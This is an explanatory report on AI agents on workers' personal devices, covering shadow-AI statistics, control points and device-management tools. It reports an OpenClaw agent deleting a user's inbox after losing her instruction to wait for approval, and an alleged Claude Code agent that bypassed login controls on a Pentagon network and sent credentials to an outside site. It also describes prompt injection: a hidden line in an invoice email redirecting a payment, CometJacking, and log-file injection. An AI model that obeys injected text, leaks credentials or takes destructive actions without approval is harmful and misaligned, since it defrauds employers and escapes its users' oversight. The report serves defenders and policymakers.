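# Governing AI assistants on personal devices used for work

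## What counts as an assistant outside an organisation's control?

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out, such as opening files, clicking buttons or sending mail. During 2026 OpenAI, Meta and other companies began offering such agents to the public as personal assistants. People connect them to laptops and phones they also use for work. An employer can configure, restrict and inspect a computer it manages, but it has few of these powers over one a worker owns. Limits on an assistant on a worker's own device have to come from the companies that make operating systems and agents, the online services the agent signs in to, the state, the user, or an employer working through one of these.

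### What makes an assistant an agent

A chatbot returns text, and the person who asked decides what to do with it. An agent carries out the next step as well. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, describe the difference as a control loop. A program reads the model's output as an instruction, a tool executes it, and the program feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next instruction. If someone asks whether a firm has paid a supplier, a chatbot can explain where to look, while an agent can search the mailbox, open the invoice, look up its number in the accounts and report back. With the right tools, the agent could also send the payment.

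Canale and Soulis count software as an agent if it connects to a language model, runs this loop, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. A script of a few dozen lines qualifies as readily as a commercial product. This is awkward for an IT department that works from a list of installed programs, because such a script has no installer.

The agent also runs with its user's privileges. A program that a person starts can normally open whatever that person's account can open, and if the person's browser is signed in to the company's accounts, so is an agent working in that browser. Makers offer settings that limit this access. Under the default settings in OpenAI's *Permission modes*, the agent in the ChatGPT desktop app can read and edit files in its workspace and must request anything further. The user can choose to switch to "full access",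 which lets the agent edit any file on the computer and run commands without approval.

### Managed and unmanaged devices

A managed device is a computer or phone whose settings an organisation can change and check remotely. An unmanaged device is one the organisation can't control in this way, typically because the worker owns it.

Much of the difference is in who holds administrator rights, which allow a person to install software for every user, change security settings and remove programs, including those that enforce somebody else's rules. On a typical office laptop, the IT department holds these rights and the employee works from an ordinary account, though some firms make exceptions for developers. On a home computer, whoever set it up holds them, because Windows and macOS both make the first account an administrator.

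An employer that manages a device can check it for AI agents. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a Windows program that an organisation installs through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. Every hour it runs as SYSTEM, a built-in Windows account with more privileges than the employee's, and checks which programs connect to language-model services, whether those programs also start command lines, and which agent configuration files are present. If it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge and blocks nothing. Even with that access, it misses some agents. In their tests, an agent that ran only occasionally turned up in about one scan in three, and they left cloud agents out of scope because these leave no trace on the laptop. The employer cannot install the detector on a home machine unless the owner agrees.

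Ownership and management usually go together, but not always. A worker can let an employer enrol a private phone, and a company laptop that nobody enrolled is unmanaged. Bring your own device (BYOD) is an arrangement under which staff use their own devices for work. Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that staff use for work without the IT department's approval, and shadow AI is an AI system used in this way. BYOD and shadow AI can occur together. If a company has approved an employee's own laptop for work but doesn't know about the agent on it, the laptop is BYOD and the agent is shadow AI.

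### The accounts clerk

Suppose an accounts clerk at a small wholesale firm works from home two days a week on the family laptop. The clerk set up the laptop and holds its administrator account, and the firm has never enrolled it. The browser stays signed in to the firm's mail and to the online service the firm uses to record and pay invoices. The clerk also pays for a personal agent, meaning an agent that an individual chooses and runs under a private account, to sort private mail and plan holidays. One day, behind on work, the clerk tells the agent to go through the week's supplier invoices and enter them for payment.

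What happens next depends a good deal on which agent the clerk has.

OpenClaw is an open-source program that the user hosts. *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, by the research firm Forrester, describes an assistant that runs on the user's own hardware or a rented cloud machine, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, forwards them to a model such as Anthropic's Claude, and acts with access to files, commands and a browser. Because it works best on a computer that is always on, many enthusiasts bought a Mac mini just to run it. The project's README presents OpenClaw as an assistant for a single operator, with one central process, the Gateway, linking models, tools and chats. Its security guidance also assumes one trusted operator per gateway. It advises people who do not trust one another to use separate gateways and credentials, and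 ideally separate operating-system accounts or machines, which is hard to follow on a family laptop with one shared login.

OpenAI's Dots run mostly off the user's device. The 29 September entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduces a dot as an always-on agent inside ChatGPT with its own cloud computer. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, set one up in the week of its launch and found that it had a virtual Linux machine and, at first, access to nothing else. Dots initially required a plan costing at least $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. For large companies with their own ChatGPT workspace, OpenAI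 launched dots as a beta that is off by default. An employer can therefore leave dots off in its workspace while an employee runs one at home for $20 a month.

Muse, which Meta announced on 8 September 2026, is also a cloud agent, hosted by Meta (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Each user gets a dedicated virtual machine that holds the agent, the user's data and the credentials for every service the user connects (Meta, 2026). People message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and most uses are free. Meta says a second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The user decides which apps Muse connects to and whether it may only read mail or also send it. Meta's announcement describes no role for employers in those choices.

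### How the agent reaches the firm's systems

The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) has the most convenient list of the ways these assistants get into an organisation. It is a trade-press article that reads like a security vendor's pitch, but the assistant makers' own pages confirm most of it.

The most orderly way is an OAuth grant, a permission by which a user lets one service act in another without handing over a password. To connect the work mailbox, the clerk signs in on the mail provider's page, reads a list of requested permissions and clicks to allow them. The mail provider then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent presents whenever it reads or sends mail. Dots and Muse do this on their makers' servers, so the clerk can shut the laptop. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, an administrator of a managed workspace may first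 have to enable the app or approve the account's domain. The clerk's subscription is personal, so there is no such administrator on OpenAI's side. The clerk can also restrict when ChatGPT reads or acts in the mailbox, but OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that those settings don't change the access granted at the mail provider. The firm's remaining control is in its own settings with the mail provider, which determine whether staff may approve outside apps. If they may, the clerk's click is the only step needed, according to The Hacker News.

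Some invoicing services offer no such connection, but nearly all have a login page. A cloud agent can open that page in its own browser and sign in with the clerk's password. Muse's virtual machine includes a browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), and Meta stores any password typed there separately so that the agent can use it without reading it. Grok Bot, a rival cloud agent that also runs on its maker's servers, has the user take over the screen for steps such as a password or a two-factor check, then continues working even if the user closes the laptop. To the invoicing service, the visit looks like the clerk logging in.

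An API key, or personal access token, is a string that a service generates in a user's account settings so that a program can connect without using the login page. The clerk would copy it into the agent once. It works wherever the agent runs, so an OpenClaw user may keep it on the laptop and a cloud agent's maker may hold it on a server. These keys tend to be long-lived, and a forgotten one can keep working for months.

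A program on the laptop may need no new credential. OpenClaw can reach whatever the machine can reach, including invoices in the downloads folder. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that ChatGPT's desktop app can operate other programs once the user has granted it two macOS permissions, Screen Recording and Accessibility. The agent then acts on the user's machine, but the model usually runs on a provider's server, which receives the text of any file the agent works on. Only a user who runs the model on the laptop avoids sending that text to a provider.

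Cloud agents can also get access to a laptop. Voorhees gave a dot access to a Mac, which worked only while the ChatGPT app was open there, and only for one Mac at a time. The Hacker News reports that Muse gained a Mac app on 18 September that reads files, notes, calendars and email with the user's permission and can take access to the full disk. Meta's launch announcement ten days earlier listed phone apps and the muse.ai website but no Mac app, so these details come from the trade article alone. Users may struggle to tell which arrangement they have. OpenAI has explained that its ChatGPT Work feature runs in the cloud on the web and on phones but can use local files and programs from the desktop app. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this explanation in July and called it an unsuccessful attempt to clarify (Willison, 2026).

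The last way in is an AI browser, a web browser with a built-in agent that can read open pages and act on them. The Hacker News gives the example of Dia, from the software company Atlassian. OpenAI has retired its own AI browser, Atlas, going by the index of its *ChatGPT* help pages, but much the same ability is still available as an extension for Google's Chrome. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app starts with no sign-ins of its own, whereas the extension, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, works in the user's existing Chrome profile, with its cookies and signed-in sessions. An agent like this acts on the user's machine. It takes the clerk the least effort, because the mail and the invoicing service are already open in two tabs. It is also the hardest for the firm to notice, since nobody grants a permission, creates a key or logs in again.

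### Who could stop the payment

Suppose the agent opens a supplier's email, copies the amount and bank details from the attached invoice, and enters them in the invoicing service. This task can pass through five control points, which are places where some party can allow, limit, record or stop what an agent does.

| Control point | Who holds it | What the holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The clerk, as the laptop's administrator | Install or remove the agent, or confine it to a separate account |
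| Operating system | Microsoft or Apple | Make programs request permission to read the screen or the disk; the clerk answers the request |
| Agent maker | OpenAI or Meta; for OpenClaw, largely the clerk, who hosts it | Require approval before certain actions, keep a log, close an account |
| Work service | The mail and invoicing providers, and the firm's administrator within the settings they offer | Refuse outside apps, revoke a token, demand a second person's approval for a payment |
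| Law | Legislators, regulators and courts | Put duties on makers, employers or users, and penalise breaches |

The firm has direct technical control in only one row, the work service. It can also give the clerk instructions and discipline them for a breach, but that depends on the employment contract and on the firm finding out about the breach.

Not every action passes all five points. Once the clerk has approved an OAuth grant to a cloud agent, the invoice travels from the mail provider to OpenAI or Meta and on to the invoicing service. It bypasses the laptop and its operating system, and enrolling the laptop would not change that. If the agent is OpenClaw running on the laptop, the device and operating system matter a great deal, and the company that supplies the model is the nearest thing to an agent maker that can turn the agent off. When an agent works in the clerk's own browser session,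 the work service loses much of its advantage because the requests come from a familiar computer and login.

The clerk's own approval applies to several rows, and its usefulness depends on which actions trigger a prompt. Meta says Muse checks with its user before "sensitive actions" such as sending an email or making a purchase. Entering a supplier's invoice for the firm to pay next week is neither. Meta decides whether it counts as sensitive, and has no way of knowing that the supplier's bank details have changed since last month unless somebody had the agent compare them.

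## How common is it, and what has gone wrong?

No published study appears to count people who, like the accounts clerk, use a personal agent for work on a computer or phone they own. Researchers have counted workers who use AI and workers who sign in to a chatbot with a private account on a company laptop, so the existing figures give only a rough sense of scale. The harm is easier to describe because several incidents since 2022 are publicly documented in detail.

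### What workers report

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) ran the largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioning 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They used representative sampling, though the samples had slightly too few people over 65 in eight countries and leaned urban in three. They put the questions about work only to people with jobs, of whom there were more than 32,000, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, paid for part of the study, and university researchers ran it independently.

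The result that travelled furthest is that 58% of employees regularly use AI at work. The full results, in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), show how little it takes to count as regular:

| How often employees intentionally use AI at work | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Never | 27% |
| A few times a year | 15% |
| Every few months | 15% |
| Monthly | 12% |
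| Weekly | 14% |
| Daily | 17% |

The 58% is the sum of the last four rows. Only 31% used AI weekly or daily. Use was much higher in emerging economies, where 72% of employees used AI at least every few months, than in advanced ones, where 49% did. "AI" included voice assistants such as Siri, which 45% of users named, as well as general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which 73% named.

The other well-known figures from this survey describe AI users, not all employees. Of these users, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools their employer provided and 18% used public tools they paid for. People could choose more than one answer, so many of the 70% also used tools from their employer.

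The 44% who admitted using AI in ways that contravene their organisation's policies include anyone who had ever done so, with 13% answering "rarely" and 31% "sometimes" or more often. If the 44% is a share of employees who use AI at work, it comes to about a third of all employees. The 61% who avoided revealing their use split in a similar way, with 19% answering "rarely", and would include someone who once didn't mention using a chatbot to tidy up an email.

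Only 40% of employees reported that their organisation had a policy on generative AI, while 41% reported that it had none and 19% did not know. Some of the people who admitted breaking policy were presumably thinking of older rules, such as those on confidential information. The survey may also understate how many people broke policy. Although it was anonymous, the researchers warn that people tend to under-report behaviour that makes them look bad.

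The main problem for home use is that the researchers asked employees which tools they used but not whose devices they used them on. The answers don't distinguish pasting a customer list into ChatGPT on an office computer from doing so on a personal laptop. The fieldwork also ended twenty months before OpenAI and Meta launched Dots and Muse.

Other surveys also measure the use of AI tools, not personal devices. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 2024 and found that 78% of those who used AI brought their own AI tools to work, according to Canale and Soulis. Microsoft sells employers an alternative to those tools. *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability* (Hale, 2026) reports a study in which two-thirds of workers used unapproved AI tools. That is hard to compare with the 44%, because a worker whose firm has no AI policy can use an unapproved tool without breaking any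 rule.

### What company software records

Telemetry, the records that software sends back automatically, doesn't rely on people to report their own behaviour truthfully. The most quoted telemetry figures come from the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) by Verizon, a US telecoms company that also sells security services. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their corporate devices, up from 15% a year earlier.

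That 45% has been interpreted in two ways. Verizon announced in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that "employee use of unapproved 'shadow AI' tripled to 45%". Underhill (2026), in the trade-press summary *2026 Verizon DBIR*, correctly read the figure as covering both approved and unapproved AI use. The report's own wording is "regular users of AI (authorized or not)", and the press release later describes the rise from 15% to 45% as a rise in frequent use of AI tools. The 45% therefore includes employees who regularly use their company's own licensed assistant.

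A better measure of unsanctioned use is Verizon's finding that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on their corporate devices, slightly fewer than the year before. If that share holds for regular users, roughly 30% of employees regularly use AI at work through an account their employer doesn't control. Their situation is the same as the clerk's, except that the employer owns the laptop.

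Some of Verizon's data on AI came from data loss prevention (DLP) software, which runs on company devices or networks and flags sensitive material on its way out. Verizon counted 858,440 DLP events involving generative AI tools. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious action by insiders in that dataset, and its share had grown fourfold in a year. The report's data run from October 2024 to November 2025, so they too predate the consumer agents of 2026.

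Akamai, which sells security and network services, reports that nearly half of all enterprise AI interactions happen in personal accounts. This differs somewhat from Verizon's figure, but both can be true because Verizon counted people and Akamai counted interactions. The figures would differ in this way if the heaviest users tend to have company accounts, and Akamai does find that a "power user" group of about 5% creates much of the exposure. Verizon's report has the broader base, with almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and incident-response firms. Its DLP figures still describe only organisations that run DLP software, which probably watch their staff more closely than a small wholesale firm does.

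For agents in particular, the closest thing to a count comes from developers' machines. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developer environments. It found at least one MCP server (a small program that gives an agent a tool to use) on 50.8% of them, and two or more AI coding environments on 43%. The same vendor estimates that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI footprint. It sells tools for finding the rest, so it has a commercial interest in that estimate, though the estimate may still be right. Developers are also an unusual group, and the sample covers only machines the vendor was able to examine.

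### The part nobody measures

Company telemetry covers only the company's own machines and networks. Canale and Soulis point out that network monitoring misses laptops outside the corporate network, and their own detector needs a managed device. Evidence about home use therefore comes almost entirely from self-reports, and the large surveys didn't cover it.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services, held between December 2025 and April 2026. People at 26 of the organisations described shadow AI as common, and one interviewee estimated that 80 or 90% of staff used it. The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early. Staff mostly used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft documents, look up regulations or get help with code.

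None of the interviewees reported a shadow agent. "It's just chat," one of them told the researchers. Their account deserves some weight, since they run the monitoring and had no obvious reason to hide agents while admitting to everything else. But they may have missed some. A few described colleagues who had built their own AI search systems over internal documents, which the IT department learned about only when the builders wanted to share them. One interviewee warned that bans may move use to personal devices, where "we can't see it at all", and another remarked that everybody has Gemini on their phone. A systematic review of 107 studies, which Canale and Soulis quote, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT. The interviews also ended five months before Dots and Muse arrived.

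Studies of data breaches cannot fill the gap either. IBM, which sells security services, found in 2025 that one in five of the breached organisations it studied had suffered a breach involving shadow AI. Breaches cost organisations with a lot of shadow AI $670,000 more on average. IBM's 2026 edition covers 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) lists shadow AI among the reasons average costs reached a record. These figures cover only organisations that were breached. The $670,000 difference could also be only partly due to shadow AI, because a firm that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to notice an intruder. The shadow AI category also doesn't distinguish between office and home computers.

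Much of the argument therefore has to rely on the incidents. They involve three kinds of harm that need different remedies: thieves steal credentials from the worker's machine, work data ends up with an outside provider, or an agent does something wrong in the worker's name.

### Stolen credentials

The clearest example of an attacker reaching a company through a home computer did not involve AI. In 2022 an intruder stole backup copies of customer data, including encrypted password vaults, from LastPass, which makes a password manager. According to the account LastPass published in early 2023, only four of its engineers had access to the decryption keys for the cloud storage that held the backups. The intruder targeted one of them at home, using a flaw in a media program on the engineer's own computer to install a keylogger, which records what a person types. The keylogger captured the engineer's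 master password after the engineer had passed the second-factor check. The intruder then opened the engineer's corporate vault and exported the keys.

Strong sign-in rules did not protect LastPass because the intruder was already on the machine an engineer used to sign in. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, fined the company £1.2 million in December 2025. It noted that one master password opened both the engineer's personal and business vaults.

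The Disney breach of 2024 also began on a computer the worker owned. According to the US Attorney's Office in Los Angeles, a Californian named Ryan Kramer posted malware on GitHub and other sites, disguised as a program for generating AI art. A Disney employee downloaded it to a personal computer, giving Kramer access to the computer and to an online account where the employee stored private and work passwords. Kramer used the passwords to get into Disney's internal messaging system, Slack, and downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of channels. He then posed as a Russian hacktivist group, threatened the employee, and published the data when the employee did not respond. Kramer agreed to plead guilty in 2025.

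In this case, which people sometimes cite as an AI incident, the promise of an AI system was the bait, but no AI system was at fault. As at LastPass, work credentials were on a private machine where the employer had no way to notice malware. SANS, a security training organisation, advises that if an infostealer (malware that collects saved passwords and signed-in sessions) turns up on a personal machine, every credential ever used there should be replaced, including corporate ones. The firm can do that only if the employee reports the infection.

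How often attackers get in through personal devices is less certain than a popular statistic suggests. Microsoft reported in 2024 that in more than 90% of attacks that reached the ransom stage, the attacker had used an unmanaged device, either to get in or to encrypt files remotely. That figure covers any machine on the network that the organisation fails to manage, including its own forgotten servers, so it doesn't measure how often home laptops are involved. It is also two years old. More recently, SANS cited a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers continue to target unmanaged devices, which is consistent with Microsoft's finding but gives no new percentage.

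An attacker who takes over an agent on a home machine also gets the token or key for every service its user has connected. OpenClaw, a self-hosted assistant, had a flaw in January 2026 that allowed such a takeover. The security firm depthfirst found that OpenClaw's control page would accept a gateway address from a link, connect to it without asking, and send it the user's access token. An attacker who got a user to click one link could then use the token to run commands through the user's real gateway. Closing the gateway to outside connections did not prevent this, because the user's own browser made the connection. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw at the end of that month.

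Attackers also used add-ons. Koi Security, another vendor, checked the 2,857 "skills" then available on OpenClaw's public marketplace and found 341 malicious ones. Many posed as useful extras and led Mac users to install an infostealer. The method is the same as in the Disney case, but these victims have an agent with standing access to their mail and files. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an entry in an incident database with AI-generated summaries, lists credential theft and malware infections among the harms that have already happened, and mentions that Meta and other companies banned the program.

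The flaws were in the software, so they exposed whichever machine hosted it. For many users that was a home computer, for others a rented server, and for some no doubt an office laptop. Public reports do not break down the victims by type of machine.

### Work data with an outside provider

Samsung barred its staff from using generative AI tools in 2023, when it learned that some of them had put confidential source code into a public chatbot. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 48% of employees who used AI admitted putting company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. Verizon found that staff sent source code to external models more often than any other type of material, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the policy violations.

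One operator in the Australian interviews had logs showing "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT". Another operator's DLP software raised over 1,300 alerts within a month. In a third case, staff had shared code containing personal information, which was a privacy breach. Most interviewees still rated the incidents as minor, and none had seen a catastrophe follow.

They may well be right about most of the uploads, but it is hard to tell because any harm would come later and somewhere else. The provider now has a copy, and how long it keeps the copy and whether it may train on it depend on the account. Akamai complains that personal accounts hide this from the employer. An unnecessary copy at a large AI company is different from a public leak like Disney's, but it can break a contract or data protection law even if no one misuses the data.

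An agent can send out more work data than a chatbot, which receives only what its user chooses to paste. The clerk's agent has to search the mailbox to find the week's invoices, and the text of every message it opens goes to the company that runs the model. A clerk who would never paste a customer's complaint into ChatGPT might send several in one afternoon without knowing it. DLP software might flag some of this on a managed laptop, but the family laptop has none.

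### Wrong or injected actions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how the AI agent OpenClaw had started deleting her inbox. She had told it to propose what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real one was much larger, and the conversation exceeded the amount of text the model can handle at once. The program compressed the earlier part into a summary, and her instruction to wait was lost. She couldn't stop it by sending messages from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and stopped it there.

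Yue owned the machine and reported no loss to an employer, but the incident is directly relevant to the clerk's situation. Her only safeguard was a sentence in the conversation, and once that sentence disappeared, nothing prevented the agent from deleting email. A mailbox permission that allowed reading but not deleting would still have worked. Stopping the agent also required physical access to the Mac mini, which an IT department would not have had.

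That case involved no outsider, but in a prompt injection someone else supplies the wrong instruction, and the agent treats text in a page, email or file as a request from its user. Suppose one of the supplier emails contains a line in white type on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the assistant should use the new account and archive the message. The program gives the model the clerk's request and the text of the email together, as one stream of words. The model usually distinguishes the user's words from the rest, but nothing guarantees that it will. If it fails, the assistant uses the clerk's login to enter a payment to a thief.

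Willison argued in 2025 that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can read private data, encounters text from strangers, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions removes the risk of theft. A mail assistant meets all three almost by definition, since anyone can write to it.

There is good evidence that the attack works. Canale and Soulis cite benchmarks in which agents with tools followed injected instructions in a substantial share of cases. Akamai describes CometJacking, an attack on AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet. The attacker hides instructions on a public web page, and when the user's agent reads the page, it can send out local files, emails and the session credentials that keep the user signed in. Eye Security, a Dutch firm, found a less obvious route in OpenClaw. A stranger could write text into the log file of any installation reachable from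 the internet, and the agent would read that text if the owner later asked it to look into a fault and it checked its own log.

There is much less evidence that this has cost employers money through home machines. The published attacks on consumer agents are mostly demonstrations by researchers and vendors, and there seems to be no public record of a named employer suffering a loss because of an instruction injected on a worker's own computer. Such losses may be rare, or they may go unrecognised, because the invoicing service would record an ordinary payment entered by the clerk, and the firm would probably look for a careless employee or a stolen password.

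Prompt injection is a worse problem in home use than in an office. The clerk uses one agent for private and work affairs, so an attacker can avoid the firm's mail filters. A message to the clerk's private address, or a web page about holiday flats, can reach an agent that also has access to the work mailbox. The clerk is also the laptop's administrator, so an agent with command-line access can do more damage on an injected command than it could from an ordinary employee's account, and there is no security team to notice unusual commands.

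### A private account on a Pentagon network

The most serious allegation of 2026 came in late October, when WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor employed by the consulting firm Accenture had connected a secure US Department of Defense system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) summarises the story in English. The system, a coding environment used by several intelligence agencies, ran on NIPRNet, a department network for unclassified information that connects to the internet under heavy security.

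According to the sources, the contractor gave the agent their login credentials so it could write code and start cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. It also saved code into the system on the contractor's behalf. It then appears to have sent the contractor's credentials and information about the network's layout to a third-party website while connecting to an outside tool. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent ran on the network for two months.

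凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese account of the WIRED story, reports that the US standards agency NIST had already marked the website as high-risk because a flaw could let attackers feed instructions to AI coding agents and steal credentials. The system held "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Developers test some code on NIPRNet before moving it to classified networks, and experts told WIRED that an attacker with the leaked credentials might plant a back door in it. WIRED reported no evidence that anyone had done so or that hackers had entered a classified system.

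Accenture disputes all the allegations. A spokesperson told WIRED that they "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", but did not say who had investigated. The Pentagon would not comment on its systems. The sources also claim that Accenture staff did not at first treat the matter as urgent and that the company initially did not report it to the government. The allegations are credible but unconfirmed, because the sources are anonymous and Accenture denies them.

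It is not clear from any of these reports whose computer the contractor was using. It could have been a government laptop, an Accenture one or a private machine. The agent worked in an environment belonging to the Department of Defense, which manages its network far more strictly than most employers could and at the time barred its staff from using Claude. The account was the contractor's own. If the sources are right, a personal agent needed only that account and a willing user's login to work for two months inside a heavily guarded system. One source told WIRED that it remains unclear whether the third-party website still has the credentials.

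## What can an employer enforce or see on a machine it does not manage?

Somebody ran the network in the Pentagon case, but the firm runs nothing on the accounts clerk's family laptop. It can gain some control if the clerk agrees to install its software, and it can set its own services to accept fewer sign-ins. Employers can buy tools for both, and these vary widely in how much of the machine they reach.

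### Managing the whole device

Device management is the most extensive option because it lets an organisation remotely control the settings of an entire computer or phone. On a Windows PC, the worker enrols the machine through a Microsoft app called Company Portal. The PC then contacts Intune, Microsoft's management service, every eight hours to fetch new policies and report its hardware and apps.

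Once a worker enrolls a personal PC, IT support can reset it to factory settings, require a password and disk encryption, block the camera or screenshots, and see the installed software, according to Microsoft's Windows guidance. Microsoft's *What information can my organization see when I enroll my device?* states that the employer never sees browsing history, email, passwords or the contents of documents. It adds that on a personal device employers normally see only the apps they manage, though some configurations reveal more. Because the Windows guidance specifically includes programs the worker installed privately, a clerk who enrolled the family laptop should expect the firm to be able to see the ChatGPT desktop app on it.

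Those lists describe what Intune itself reports. An employer can also use Intune to install its own software, which may inspect much more of the machine. Agent Detector, which Canale and Soulis built, briefly reads parts of other programs' memory. They designed it to ignore prompts and documents, but an employer could install a program that reads them.

The firm can turn off or block some agents on an enrolled PC. Windows 11 includes a small agent that finds and changes system settings, and administrators can turn it off with a Microsoft policy. For other makers' agents, Canale and Soulis describe a Microsoft feature, still in preview, that lists unapproved AI programs on enrolled machines. It recognises named products, including ChatGPT Desktop and Claude Desktop, and can block one of the listed agents. A script that the clerk's agent wrote last week has no product name for the feature to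 recognise.

The owner of an enrolled laptop is still its administrator. Canale and Soulis concede that a detector "cannot win against a determined local administrator". On Apple devices that users enrol themselves, removing the enrolment profile also removes every setting and work app that came with it, according to Apple's *Device management security overview*. Apple's *Managing Devices and Corporate Data* limits non-removable management to devices the organisation owns.

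Full management therefore lets the firm's IT support erase a computer that holds the family's photographs, and many workers are reluctant to agree to this. The clerk could also end the firm's control at any time, and full management does nothing about Dots or Muse, which don't need the laptop.

### A separate space for work

Android offers a less drastic option, the work profile, which is a second set of apps and data on the same phone. The employer controls only that set. To create the profile, the worker installs a control app the employer has chosen and accepts its terms. According to Google's *What policies is my organization enforcing on my device?*, the employer can then delete work data, suspend the profile and restrict sharing between the work and personal sides of the phone. It can also see which apps use work data, the work apps' network traffic, and the phone's model, number and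 operating system, but it cannot see the personal apps.

The employer therefore cannot see or remove a personal agent on the private side of the phone, but it can limit what the agent gets from the work side. Google lists a setting that, inside the work profile, blocks screen captures and Circle to Search, a feature that analyses whatever is on the screen. Cerberus, which sells device-management software, documents another setting, for Android 16 and later, that controls whether personal apps may call functions that work apps offer. Calling these functions is one way an assistant could operate a work app without looking at the screen.

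Microsoft's *Manage AI on Android with Intune* describes controls that depend largely on who owns the phone. On a company-owned phone, administrators can stop people installing AI apps and, if the company fully manages the phone, prevent assistants from receiving screen content anywhere on it. For a worker's own phone, the guide describes how the employer can block AI websites in the work browser, disable the component that runs Google's Gemini Nano model on the phone, and turn off AI features added by the phone's maker, such as Samsung's Galaxy AI, if the maker provides settings for this.

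Apple's equivalent is User Enrollment, for iPhones, iPads and Macs that the worker owns. The worker signs in with a second Apple account that the organisation controls, and the device encrypts work data separately. Apple states that administrators can manage only the organisation's accounts, settings and information, not the user's personal account. The employer can't erase the whole device, although it can under the fuller form of enrolment.

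Some restrictions still affect the worker's private use. Apple's *Device management service User Enrollment information* lists one that signs the user out of outside AI services connected to Apple's assistant and allows only anonymous use of them. Others block Siri or stop the user from saving screenshots and screen recordings.

The separation is weaker on a Mac than on a phone. On iPhones and iPads, an employer can prevent work documents from opening in personal apps and control what people paste from work apps into personal ones. Apple lists neither restriction for Macs. These are the restrictions that would matter most for a file-reading agent such as OpenClaw, which people tend to run on a computer.

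### Managing only the work apps

App management sets rules inside particular work apps without managing the device itself. Microsoft's *Screen capture and Google Assistant* describes one such rule for Android. When the worker uses a protected app with a work account, the phone blocks screen captures and stops Google Assistant and Circle to Search from reading the organisation's data there. The worker can still use the assistant for everything else.

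On a personal Windows PC, Microsoft's version works through its Edge browser. The clerk would sign in to Edge with the firm's account, and the browser would keep work pages in a separate profile. The firm could then control copying, printing and the transfer of data out of that profile, and wipe the work data remotely. It gets no access to the rest of the laptop.

A firm that turns on app management has to choose the restrictions itself, because the default settings allow almost everything. According to Microsoft's *App protection policy settings for Windows*, users can by default send work data to any destination, copy and paste it anywhere, and print it. The default time limits are stricter. The app blocks access to work data after 12 hours offline and deletes the data after 90 days.

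The firm can also set a maximum threat level, so that a laptop with known malware loses access. That would help against the kind of infection that led to the Disney breach, but it would not normally catch an agent that the clerk installed on purpose, because such a program is not malware.

Microsoft's app rules don't apply on a Windows PC that some organisation already manages, so clients couldn't use them on a contractor's laptop if another company managed it. Microsoft has since announced an optional setting that covers these laptops and saves protected downloads to the client's OneDrive storage instead of the laptop's disk.

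### Checking the device at sign-in

A worker can bypass the protected browser by opening the firm's mail in Chrome, unless the firm uses conditional access. Conditional access allows a sign-in only if the user, device or app meets set conditions. Microsoft's *Require an app protection policy on Windows devices* explains how to write a rule for its Office 365 apps that requires a Windows PC either to run a protected app or to be a managed device that complies with the firm's policies.

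The clerk has to accept only one of those two arrangements, but without either the laptop cannot open the firm's mail. Of the tools here, this one affects a personal agent most. An agent working in the clerk's ordinary Chrome window loses access to the mailbox when the clerk does. A cloud agent that tries to sign in from its own browser also fails, because that machine is neither managed by the firm nor running the firm's protected browser.

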